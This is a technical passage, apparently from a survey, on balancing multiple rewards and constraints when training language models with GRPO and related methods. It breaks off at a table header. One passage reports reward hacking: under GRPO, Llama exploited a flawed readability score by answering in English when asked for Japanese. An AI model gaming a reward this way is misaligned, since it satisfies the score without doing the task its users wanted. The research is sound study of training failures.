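Ichihara and colleagues first tested their method, MO-GRPO, on a choice among 50 actions. Three rewards had random noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. They also subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second, which made the two negatively correlated. Over five random seeds, GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three. All three rewards have their highest expected value at the same action, so the experiment shows that a noisy reward can interfere with learning more precise ones, but it doesn't test constraints that favour different outputs.

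In experiments closer to practical use, they trained three small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one score for accuracy (BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality) and one for readability. Both scores averaged between 0 and 1, but readability had the larger spread throughout training. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then compared the translations with those of the untrained model, whose preference rate is 50% by definition.

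| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
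| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |

GRPO raised readability but lowered accuracy in all three models. Llama learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by not writing in Japanese. One of its outputs was a simple English paraphrase, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. When Llama translated into Chinese, the share of outputs in a language other than Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7% under GRPO and fell to 5.6% under MO-GRPO.

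The readability score caused part of the problem because it wrongly rewarded English. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for outputs in the wrong language, only 1.2% of GRPO's outputs were in the wrong language, and the judge preferred its translations 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO. Equal influence therefore mattered most when the model could exploit a flaw in one of the scores.

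Standardising within each group wasn't essential either. Ichihara and colleagues estimated the mean and spread of each score once, on older data, and kept them fixed during training. This prevented the failure nearly as well, and they conclude that the scores only need a reasonable scale. Fixed values are riskier when the prompts vary, though, because a score's mean can depend on the prompt. Llama's readability score averaged 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social media posts.

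In another test, one reward came from a model that tends to favour long answers, and the other measured how closely an answer matched a reference length. Training with MO-GRPO barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for two important but conflicting rewards, though a user who wanted the scores to improve might disagree. They also acknowledge that they did not use human judges or test a practical task with more than two rewards.

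*Two is better than one* (2026) isolates the effect of standardisation more clearly by changing only how a 1.5-billion-parameter model's two rewards are combined. When the rewards are summed before being standardised, the reward with the smaller spread loses influence in exact proportion to the ratio of the standard deviations. Accuracy on the tested benchmarks peaked early and then gradually declined with this method, but stayed at its peak through training when each reward was standardised separately.

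GDPO, proposed by Liu and colleagues, also standardises each reward within its group. It then standardises the summed advantages over the whole training batch, so that updates don't grow with the number of rewards. Their main argument for GDPO is that GRPO loses information. Suppose a group has two outputs and two pass/fail constraints, and one output fails both. GRPO gives the outputs advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other output meets one constraint or both. GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 if it meets one, and −1.41 and 1.41 if it meets both.

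For the tool-calling task, Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models five times with each method and tested them on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
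| 3B | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

Correctness and format both improved under GDPO, which suggests that it did more than shift influence from one reward to the other. Correctness had a range six times as wide as format's, so one would expect equalising their influence to help format and perhaps hurt correctness.

The run that scored 0% on format also needs another explanation. Removing the division by each group's spread changes how much each group counts, though not the balance between correctness and format within a group. If all four outputs in a group have the same correctness score and differ only in format, their total rewards have a small spread, and dividing by it enlarges the format signal. Without the division, groups with large differences in correctness probably dominated the batch.

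Hu and colleagues compared GRPO and GDPO in a separate test on code, measuring the average pass rate over four benchmarks for four model sizes. The two methods were within 0.2 percentage points of each other for the three smaller models, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead for the largest. The benefit of equalising depends on the task.

### A hard constraint and an easy one

In their mathematics experiments, Liu and colleagues gave two pass/fail rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The ranges were equal, but the length limit was much easier to learn. They trained for 500 steps with 16 outputs per problem. The results for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, were:

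| Training | Correct | Over the length limit | Sum of the two pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 91.5% | 0.38 |
| GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% | 1.12 |
| GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% | 1.23 |

Under GRPO, the equal-weight average of the two pass rates rose from 0.19 to 0.56, even though the pass rate for the harder constraint fell. Anyone watching only the average would have missed that decline.

The result was worse for a user who cares mainly about correctness, but better for one who strictly needs short, correct answers, because the share of answers meeting both constraints rose. Before training, that share was at most 8.5%, since only 8.5% of answers were within the length limit. Afterwards, it was at least 12.3%, since the two pass rates added up to 112.3% and any excess over 100% must come from answers that meet both.

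The loss of accuracy also has more than one possible cause. Some AIME problems may need more than 4,000 tokens of reasoning. If so, no training method could keep every correct answer within the limit. On the other four benchmarks, where the untrained model exceeded the limit less often, GRPO raised accuracy on three and lowered it by 0.7 points on the fourth. On AIME, even GDPO reduced the accuracy of two larger models, from 55.4% to 53.1% and from 63.7% to 56.9%.

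The order of events during training fits the difficulty explanation better. Under both methods, the length reward almost reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more fully under GDPO, while under GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps. As the calculation with logits suggests, standardising each score reduces the early advantage of an easy constraint but doesn't remove it.

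Liu and colleagues tried giving the easy constraint, length, less weight. On the 7B version of the model, they lowered its weight from 1 to 0.25 and kept the weight of correctness at 1. They also tried a *conditioned* length reward, which an answer gets only if it is both short and correct. A wrong answer then earns nothing, a long correct one earns 1, and a short correct one earns 1 plus the length weight. The untrained model got 55.4% of the AIME problems right and exceeded the length limit 85.6% of the time.

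| Length reward | Length weight | GRPO: correct | GRPO: over limit | GDPO: correct | GDPO: over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.00 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Plain | 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| Plain | 0.50 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| Plain | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |
| Conditioned | 1.00 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| Conditioned | 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
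| Conditioned | 0.50 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| Conditioned | 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

With the plain reward, cutting the length weight to a quarter still left more than 95% of answers within the limit. Liu and colleagues conclude that weights don't reliably set priorities when the constraints differ greatly in difficulty. That seems right about length, but lowering the weight did help GRPO's accuracy, which rose with every reduction, by 3.1 points in total. A fourfold change in weight is also small next to the 25-fold gap in the example with logits. When one answer can meet both constraints, any positive weights have the same optimum, so the weights should matter mostly when the constraints conflict or while the policy is still learning.

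Conditioning had a larger effect. At equal weights, it raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above that of the untrained model, but over-length answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under GRPO, they rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. Conditioning may not have produced more answers that were both short and correct. Based on these figures, GDPO's share of such answers was between 52.9% and 53.1% with the plain reward, and between 45.4% and 57.7% with the conditioned reward.

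### Should a score that varies more have more influence?

Not everyone agrees that scores should have equal influence. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, argue that a reward with a large spread within a group carries a stronger learning signal, while one with a small spread is mostly noise. Their method standardises each reward separately, as GDPO does, but then weights reward i by its own standard deviation:

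weight of reward i = w_i σ_i / Σ w_l σ_l

where w_i is the weight the designer chose. The σ_i in this weight cancels the σ_i by which standardisation divided the reward, so the advantage becomes

A_j = Σ w_i (C_i(y_j) − mean of C_i) / Σ w_l σ_l

DVAO's advantage has the same numerator as GRPO's when GRPO standardises the plain weighted sum, so DVAO restores the unequal influence within a group that MO-GRPO and GDPO remove. The only difference is the denominator. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the sum, while DVAO divides by the sum of the weighted standard deviations, which is never smaller. With two uncorrelated scores of equal spread and weight, DVAO's advantages are about 0.71 times GRPO's. The difference is larger when the scores mostly oppose each other, because the sum then varies little and GRPO scales up the variation that remains.

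Jiang and colleagues tested the method with rewards for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | 4B model: correct | 4B model: within limit | 8B model: correct | 8B model: within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.78% | 90.41% | 33.31% | 94.28% |
| GRPO on the plain average | 38.99% | 96.39% | 46.26% | 98.71% |
| Separate standardisation | 38.75% | 96.23% | 45.42% | 98.84% |
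| GDPO | 13.41% | 97.81% | 14.69% | 99.99% |
| DVAO | 42.19% | 99.91% | 47.49% | 99.92% |

GDPO protected accuracy in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, but here it reduced accuracy to about half that of the untrained model. One possible reason is that these models already met the length limit more than 90% of the time. If one answer in a group of 16 is too long, standardising the length score gives that answer an advantage of −3.87 for length and each of the others 0.26. Rare failures can therefore keep a constraint's influence large even when the policy almost always meets it.

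This can't be the whole explanation, because separate standardisation enlarges rare failures in the same way, yet its results were close to those of the plain average. Unlike that method, GDPO also standardises over the batch, a step that Liu and colleagues had found to make training more stable. The collapse may therefore come from that step or from an implementation detail. Each figure comes from a single trained model.

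DVAO and the plain average balance the rewards identically within each group, so DVAO's lead has to come from the size of its updates. Hu and colleagues' CorrGRPO also keeps the numerator and changes only the denominator. They were concerned that one large reward can dominate the standard deviation of the sum. In their worked example, one reward supplied 91% of the sum's variance despite being only weakly correlated with the other two, so they replaced the covariances in the denominator with correlations. Average pass rates on code were 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than with GRPO. Some of the trouble with averaged rewards may therefore come from how GRPO scales its updates rather than from which constraint has the most influence.

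Much of the disagreement comes from treating all variation in scores alike. A score may vary because of its units, which should have no influence. Jiang and colleagues avoided differences in scale by keeping every reward between 0 and 1. A score may also vary because the policy meets the constraint only some of the time, which is when there is most to learn. Finally, a score may vary because it is a poor measurement, like the noisiest reward in the 50-action experiment. Jiang and colleagues concede that DVAO may give such a reward too much weight.

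*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* standardises each reward and then multiplies its weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the reward's current average as a fraction of its possible range and γ sets the strength of the discount. Suppose an output has a standardised score of 1.5 for format and −1 for correctness. With equal weights, its advantage is 0.5, so training makes the output more probable. If s is 0.95 for format and 0.3 for correctness, and γ is 1, the weights become 0.05 and 0.7. The advantage is then about −0.63, so training makes the output less probable.

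The method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, although each configuration had only one training run. Its weakness is that constraints the policy cannot meet keep nearly their full weight indefinitely, because their averages stay low.

The table compares these choices using the logit example. It gives the push on a pass/fail constraint at three pass rates, relative to the push at 50% under the same method, for large groups and γ = 1.

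| Pass rate | Plain average or DVAO | Separate standardisation | Standardisation with discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

The plain average gives the least influence to hard constraints. Standardising each constraint separately increases their influence, but it also increases the influence of constraints that the policy almost always satisfies. The discount removes this side effect.

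### The case for equal weights

Research outside machine learning provides a respectable case for equal weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) describes a study in which he predicted faculty ratings of 111 psychology students from an admissions test, their college grades and the selectivity of their college. Weights fitted to part of the data gave predictions that correlated 0.38 with the ratings of other students, while equal weights on the standardised predictors gave 0.48. The admissions committee's judgements correlated 0.19 with the ratings, although only 23 of the students could be included in that comparison.

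Equal weights can outperform fitted weights because fitted weights are unstable in small samples. Dawes estimated that fitting needs 15 to 20 observations per predictor to do better than equal weighting. Someone designing a reward for 21 constraints often has no such data, so guessed unequal weights may well do worse than equal ones.

Dawes's result has two conditions. The first is that the variables must be standardised, which he illustrates with two applicants. One has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers puts the first applicant far ahead, because grades barely affect the total. Dawes gives the usual ranges as 500 to 800 for the test and 3.0 to 4.0 for grades. Rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 gives the first applicant a total of 1.13 and the second 1.30, which reverses the order.

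A higher value of each variable must also predict a better outcome. Dawes predicted how happy couples were from how often they made love minus how often they argued, subtracting the second rate because frequent arguing suggests less happiness. Among 27 people, the difference had a correlation of 0.40 with happiness, although neither variable was a significant predictor by itself.

Constraint scores always meet the second condition, because a higher score means that the output comes closer to meeting the constraint. They meet the first only if the designer standardises them, as researchers have done in molecular training by putting the scores on a common scale. Even then, they differ from Dawes's predictors in two ways. His predictors were all evidence about one outcome, so good grades could reasonably make up for a poor test score, but a correct format can't make up for a wrong answer. He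 was also ranking a fixed set of students, whereas reinforcement learning changes the outputs that it ranks. As the policy learns to meet the easier constraints, their scores vary less, so weights that balance the scores at the start of training may not balance them later.

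## How can constraints cancel one another?

Constraints can cancel one another when their scores are added up, when the training algorithm turns scores into advantages, and when it combines the gradients that would improve each constraint. At each of these steps, a gain on one constraint can offset a loss on another. This is the right result when the policy can't do better on one constraint without doing worse on the other, but sometimes the policy could have improved on both and training fails to make that improvement.

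### Cancelling scores

Wei and colleagues scored each of their 20 chemical groups +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong, so a right group cancels a wrong one. A molecule with 10 groups right and 10 wrong has an average group score of 0. There are 184,756 ways to get exactly 10 of the 20 groups right, and they all earn the same reward. Two molecules could even have opposite results on every group and still earn the same reward.

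Averaging causes a problem when it gives different molecules the same reward. Twenty pass/fail scores can form 1,048,576 patterns, but their average has only 21 possible values. If every molecule in a GRPO group satisfies 10 of the 20 constraints, all the advantages are zero, even if no two molecules fail the same set of constraints. An average of zero is harmless in itself, since scoring each constraint 0 or 1 would give the same advantages under GRPO.

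Equal weights produce such ties because they make the constraints interchangeable. Training still has the right target, since a molecule with 11 groups right scores higher than one with 10. But the average provides less information about each molecule than the 20 separate scores do.

### Cancelling advantages

Suppose a group of three outputs is scored on two pass/fail constraints. The first two outputs meet only constraint 1 and the third meets only constraint 2, so the scores are (1, 1, 0) for constraint 1 and (0, 0, 1) for constraint 2. Each output's scores add up to 1, so GRPO gives every output an advantage of zero.

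Liu and colleagues use this case to argue for GDPO, which standardises each score before adding them up, and claim that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. With equal weights, it doesn't. The standardised scores are

constraint 1: (0.71, 0.71, −1.41)
constraint 2: (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41)

and they add up to zero for every output. GDPO's final step, standardising over the whole batch, doesn't help. The advantages in each group sum to zero, so the batch mean is zero, and dividing zero by a standard deviation leaves it at zero.

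The same thing happens whenever two scores have the same total for every output. If C_2 = c − C_1, the two scores have the same spread and deviate from their means by equal and opposite amounts, so their standardised versions add up to zero. Standardising two equally weighted scores separately therefore never breaks a tie among all the totals in a group, though it sometimes does with three scores. For example, the scores (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) also give every output a total of 1, but their standardised versions add up to 0.15, 0.15, −0.15 and −0.15.

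Standardising also helps when only some of the totals tie, as in this group of four:

| Output | Constraint 1 | Constraint 2 | Advantage from the total | Sum of standardised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GRPO gives the first three outputs the same advantage. Standardising each constraint's reward separately gives output 1 a larger advantage because it meets the constraint that fewer outputs meet. This is useful if few outputs meet the constraint because it is hard, but in a group of four the difference may just be luck.

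Whether the zero update in the group of three is a mistake depends on whether a single response could meet both constraints. If an answer has to stay under 50 words and also include a 100-word quotation, no response can do both, and an update could only favor one constraint over the other. But suppose constraint 1 is about the format of the opening line and constraint 2 is about the final answer. The first two outputs then have a good opening, the third has a good final answer, and a single response could have both. Ideally, training would reinforce the opening of the first two and the final answer of the third. GRPO can't do this because it gives every token of an output the same advantage, which here is zero.

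If openings and endings vary independently, the cancellation slows learning but doesn't stop it. Other groups will contain outputs that meet both constraints or neither, and comparing these outputs makes good openings and good endings more likely.

### Conflicting gradients

Let g_i be the gradient of constraint i's expected score, which is the direction in parameter space that raises this score fastest. A small step of size η in direction d changes the expected score by about η d·g_i, where the dot is the inner product. For two equally weighted constraints, the averaged direction is d = (g_1 + g_2)/2.

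Two gradients *conflict* if their inner product is negative, which means that the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. This is the definition in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), which expresses it through the cosine of the angle. A conflict doesn't always cause harm, though. Per unit of step size, the averaged step changes the first score by

(|g_1|² + g_1·g_2)/2

which is negative only if the inner product is negative and larger in size than |g_1|². The table shows three conflicts, all with g_1 = (1, 0).

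| g_2 | Averaged step | Change in score 1 | Change in score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 1) | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| (−2, 2) | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | 3 |
| (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, both constraints improve even though their gradients conflict. In the second, constraint 2 has the longer gradient, so the step makes constraint 1 worse. In the third, the gradients are exact opposites, so the step is zero.

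Several algorithms try to prevent this harm. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm, MGDA, works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of each constraint separately.
2. Find the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible.
3. Take a step along that sum, or stop if its length is zero.

For the shortest combination d, d·g_i is at least |d|² for every constraint, so a small step along d improves them all. In the second row of the table, the weights 10/13 and 3/13 give a step of about (0.31, 0.46), which raises both scores by about 0.31.

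PCGrad, the method that *Gradient Surgery* introduced, changes the gradients themselves. It also computes them separately, but then checks each pair for a conflict. If g_i conflicts with g_j, PCGrad removes the part of g_i that points against g_j:

g_i ← g_i − (g_i·g_j / |g_j|²) g_j

PCGrad leaves gradients that don't conflict unchanged, then adds the resulting gradients. In the second row, g_1 becomes (0.5, 0.5) and g_2 becomes (0, 2). Half their sum is (0.25, 1.25), which raises the first score by 0.25 and the second by 2. PCGrad keeps two thirds of the averaged step's gain on constraint 2, while MGDA keeps about a tenth.

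With more than two constraints, removing one conflict can create another, and PCGrad goes through the pairs in random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that this random order is particularly important for good results, which suggests that removing the conflicting part may not always be right. It adds that PCGrad's convergence guarantee covers only two tasks with convex losses.

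MGDA and PCGrad can't help when two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) shows that both methods can stop at points where training on a plain sum would continue. If g_2 were (−3, 0), the averaged step would gain 3 on the second score and lose 1 on the first, while MGDA and PCGrad wouldn't move. Stopping is better if the user can't accept any loss on constraint 1, but a user who cares about the total would do better with the averaged step.

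### Do these methods outperform a plain sum?

Kurin and colleagues found little evidence of such cancellation in multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks and training adds up the losses. They compared an equal-weight sum with MGDA, PCGrad and other specialised methods on three image benchmarks with 2 to 40 tasks. No method consistently outperformed the sum when it was trained with standard safeguards against overfitting, such as early stopping. The sum also took much less computation, because it needs one gradient per update instead of one per task. On the benchmark with 40 tasks, PCGrad was about 35 times slower.

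Kurin and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning experiments on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot tasks, with sets of 10 and 50 tasks. Again, no specialised method was significantly better than the plain sum, although PCGrad's average was slightly higher on the larger set. A run with 50 tasks took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA. Earlier studies had found PCGrad ahead, but Kurin and colleagues strengthened the plain sum with ordinary stabilising techniques, including better reward normalisation. Their result therefore supports equal weights on rewards with comparable scales, but not necessarily on raw rewards.

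Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods mostly act as regularisers, which reduce overfitting. Without any safeguards, the plain sum quickly drove the training loss of every image task towards its optimum, so conflicting gradients can't have been much of an obstacle there. They present regularisation as only a partial explanation and don't rule out settings where the plain sum does worse.

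Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested weighted sums more generally. They trained networks to translate English into French and one other language, keeping the networks small so that the tasks would interfere more. For each language pair, they trained 54 models with a weighted sum, one for each combination of nine weightings and six learning rates, and plotted the best trade-offs. For French with Chinese and French with German, the results of MGDA, PCGrad and the other methods fell on the same trade-off curve as the weighted sums. In most runs, these methods' task weights barely changed during training.

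The French and Romanian pair was different because it had far less Romanian data. Weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results on both languages at once. The specialised methods stayed close to equal weights and did significantly worse. On a street-scene benchmark where one task's loss was about ten times the other's, most of the best models were trained with a weight below 0.2 on the larger loss. These experiments support using weighted sums, but they don't show that the weights should be equal.

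Xin and colleagues also suggest why earlier papers had reported gains. When a search covered only three learning rates, the best result varied six to seven times as much with the choice of those three as with the random seed. A poorly tuned baseline can therefore make a new method look better than it is. Computing separate gradients also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. Using that time to train a network with four times as many layers improved results in both languages, which none of the specialised methods had done.

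In reply, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, showed that tuning the weights of a weighted sum can't always reach every Pareto-optimal result. They analysed linear networks in which k tasks share a hidden layer of width q. If q is at least k, the network can reach the best possible linear fit on every task at once, and any positive weights will achieve this. If q is smaller, the tasks compete for capacity. With q = 1, the achievable results form 2^(k−1) curved surfaces, and a balanced Pareto-optimal result can lie in a valley where several surfaces meet and no weighted sum has its optimum. MGDA can end up there, because it stops wherever no direction improves every task.

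They confirmed this on SARCOS, a dataset for predicting the torques in a robot arm, using three of the torques as tasks and a network with a hidden layer of width 1. With 100,000 random weightings, the results clustered near the corners and along parts of the edges of the Pareto front, where the network does well on only one or two tasks. MGDA and a variant of it each found a balanced result in the middle.

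Hu and colleagues say they don't aim to refute Xin and colleagues, whose experiments they value. Their analysis covers only linear networks whose hidden layer is either the smallest possible or just too narrow to fit every task, and it assumes that all tasks have the same inputs. They also show that choosing randomly between two networks removes the limit, much as random policies do for concave fronts. The two positions are compatible if most practical networks have enough capacity for their tasks, which seems likely for large ones.

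More capacity can resolve a conflict between tasks, because a network that knows which task it is doing can respond to each separately. It can't resolve every conflict between constraints on a single output, since no answer can be both under 50 words and over 100. But MGDA and PCGrad can't produce such an answer either, so the case for a plain sum largely applies to constraints too.

### Real trade-offs and lost information

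Nearly opposite gradients don't prove that two constraints are incompatible. Suppose a policy chooses among three outputs that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. It has one logit per output, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The gradients of the two pass rates with respect to the logits are

g_1 = (0.2401, −0.2499, 0.0098)
g_2 = (−0.2499, 0.2401, 0.0098)

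The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is −0.998, so they look almost completely opposed even though a perfect output exists. Their average is (−0.0049, −0.0049, 0.0098), only 3.5% as long as either gradient. The cancellation loses nothing useful here, because the part that cancelled would only have moved probability between the two flawed outputs. The remaining step makes the perfect output more probable and both flawed outputs less probable. MGDA takes the same step, and PCGrad takes a step about twice as long in the same direction.

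The greater danger is that a group contains no perfect output, which has a 72% chance of happening in a group of 16. Every output then meets exactly one constraint and all the totals tie, so neither GRPO nor separate standardisation produces an update. How fast the policy learns therefore depends mainly on how often it samples the perfect output.

Ambadkar and colleagues attribute more of the problem to cancellation itself. In simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk fast while using little energy, they found that the gradients of different objectives conflicted in 36% to 53% of training steps. Adding the advantages together cancelled as much as 50% to 65% of their combined size. For example, if an action has advantages of +1 and −0.9 on two equally weighted objectives, the weighted sizes add up to 0.95 but the weighted sum is only 0.05, so about 95% has cancelled.

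The paper's own analysis shows that this loss of size is often harmless. Gradients are additive, so adding the advantages first gives the same update as computing a gradient for each objective and adding those. The exception is PPO's *clipping*, which limits how far an update can move the policy. PPO tracks the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. Once the ratio leaves a window around 1 (0.8 to 1.2 in these experiments), PPO ignores any advantage that would push it further out.

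Suppose the ratio for the action above has risen past 1.2. Its total advantage is +0.05, so PPO clips the ratio and the action contributes nothing to the update. Ambadkar and colleagues instead clip each objective separately before adding them. The +1 then has no effect, but the −0.9 still makes the action less probable. They see this as recovering a valid signal that is lost when the advantages are added before clipping.

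That interpretation is debatable, because the action is slightly better than average overall, yet the update still pushes against it. Outside the window, separately clipped objectives can only push the ratio back towards 1, so the method may work partly by restraining large updates more strongly. It did improve results. The table gives the hypervolume in units of 100,000, averaged over five seeds, for three simulated robots. Each policy had to cover a range of weightings, not just equal weights.

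| Robot | Add, then clip | Standardise, add, then clip | Clip separately, then add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 1.50 | 2.67 | 3.76 |
| Hopper | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| Ant | 1.53 | 1.60 | 1.91 |

Ambadkar and colleagues credit separate clipping with most of the gain, which is true for the hopper and the ant. For the humanoid, slightly more than half of the gain came from standardising the advantages.

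GRPO uses the same clipping, so the order of adding and clipping could matter for language models too. The order makes no difference if the algorithm makes only one update per batch of outputs, because every ratio is still exactly 1. The loss of size matters even less, since GRPO scales up whatever variation remains in the total. Jiang and colleagues consider such enlarged advantages a source of unstable training, so updates that are too large may be as much of a problem as updates that are too small.

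Their experiments also give an indirect measure of how much two constraints interfere in a language model. Besides training on correctness and length together, they trained each model on correctness alone. These are averages over the same five mathematics benchmarks as before:

| Training | 4B model: correct | 4B model: within limit | 8B model: correct | 8B model: within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
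| Correctness only | 39.91% | 77.84% | 52.57% | 63.47% |
| Plain average of both | 38.99% | 96.39% | 46.26% | 98.71% |
| DVAO | 42.19% | 99.91% | 47.49% | 99.92% |

With the plain average, adding the length constraint lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points and the larger model's by 6.3. The smaller model's loss doesn't seem to reflect a real trade-off, because DVAO did better than correctness-only training on both measures. The 0.9-point difference could also be noise. The larger model's loss is harder to avoid, since even DVAO was 5.1 points below correctness-only training. When trained only for correctness, that model exceeded the length limit in more than a third of its answers, and some of its correct answers probably needed the extra length.

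## Why is it hard to find an output that meets many constraints?

An output that meets every constraint has the highest possible average score, but training can still fail to find one. Such outputs may be so rare that the policy never samples one. A KL penalty can also keep most of the probability on near-misses, and a policy that improves in small steps can get stuck where no small step helps.

### How rare full solutions are

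Call an output that meets every constraint a *full solution*, and let p_i be the share of the reference model's outputs that meet constraint i. If the constraints are independent, the share of full solutions is

J = p_1 · p_2 · … · p_k

so each new constraint multiplies J by its own pass rate. The table gives the average number of outputs one has to sample from the reference model to get one full solution.

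| Pass rate of each constraint | 5 constraints | 10 constraints | 20 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 87 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

In the last case, only about one in 16,400 groups of 64 outputs contains an output that meets every constraint. Pass rates matter as much as the number of constraints, since 20 constraints with pass rates of 0.9 are easier to meet together than five with pass rates of 0.5.

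The share of strings sampled from the prior that pass each constraint is a better guide to the difficulty of Wei and colleagues' molecular search than the number of possible strings, which they use to describe it. That number is up to 87^140, but the prior gives almost all of those strings a negligible probability. They also sampled 1,000 strings from the prior and averaged the score for each chemical group, which is −1 or +1 for each string. The score for benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms, averaged about 0.8. On this scale, that means 90% of the strings passed, although the paper reads it as 80%. If all 20 groups were this easy and independent, one string in 8 would pass every constraint, compared with one in 87 at a pass rate of 80%.

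When constraints are linked, the formula needs conditional pass rates:

J = p(1) · p(2 given 1) · p(3 given 1 and 2) · …

Far more outputs can meet every constraint when those that meet one are more likely to meet the others. Suppose half of a model's molecules are small and meet each of 20 constraints 90% of the time, while the other half are large and meet each constraint 10% of the time. Each constraint has an overall pass rate of 50%, but about 6% of the molecules meet all 20, roughly 64,000 times as many as if the constraints were independent.

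Negative dependence has the opposite effect. Suppose the 20 constraints form ten unrelated pairs. Outputs still meet each constraint half the time, but an output that meets one constraint in a pair meets the other only 10% of the time. The probability of meeting both constraints in a pair is then 0.05 instead of 0.25, so outputs that meet all 20 are almost ten million times rarer than under independence.

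Wei and colleagues noticed that molecules with an allylic oxidation site, one of their groups, seldom contained an aldehyde, and they suggested that some constraints might be mutually exclusive. The constraints in a complete list can't be strictly mutually exclusive, because they computed each list from a real molecule, which meets every constraint in it. Negative dependence, where meeting one constraint makes meeting another less likely, is enough to explain what they saw.

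These figures describe the reference model, and training changes them. With 20 independent constraints and pass rates of 0.5, an all-or-nothing reward (1 for a full solution and 0 for everything else) would at first give the policy a learning signal in only one group in 16,400. The average reward differs between outputs in almost every group. If training on the average raises each pass rate from 0.5 to 0.8, full solutions become about 12,000 times more common, even if the policy never sampled one during training. When the constraints don't interfere with one another, partial credit can therefore lead to outputs that the reference model almost never produces.

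### How a KL penalty can favour near-misses

Partial credit has to compete with the KL penalty. To see which policy the penalty allows, take any reward r(y) and consider the training objective

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Define a new policy π* by

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

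r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is π*. It gives each output a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose there are 20 pass/fail constraints, β is 0.05, and near-misses that meet 19 constraints are 100 times as common under the reference model as full solutions. With the equal-weight average, a full solution scores 1 and a near-miss scores 0.95. The gap is 0.05, so the best policy multiplies the odds of a full solution over a near-miss by only exp(0.05/0.05) = e, or about 2.7. Near-misses are therefore still about 37 times as common as full solutions. The table shows each kind of output's share of their combined probability.

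| Reward | Gap between full solution and near-miss | Factor in favour of full solution | Share of full solutions |
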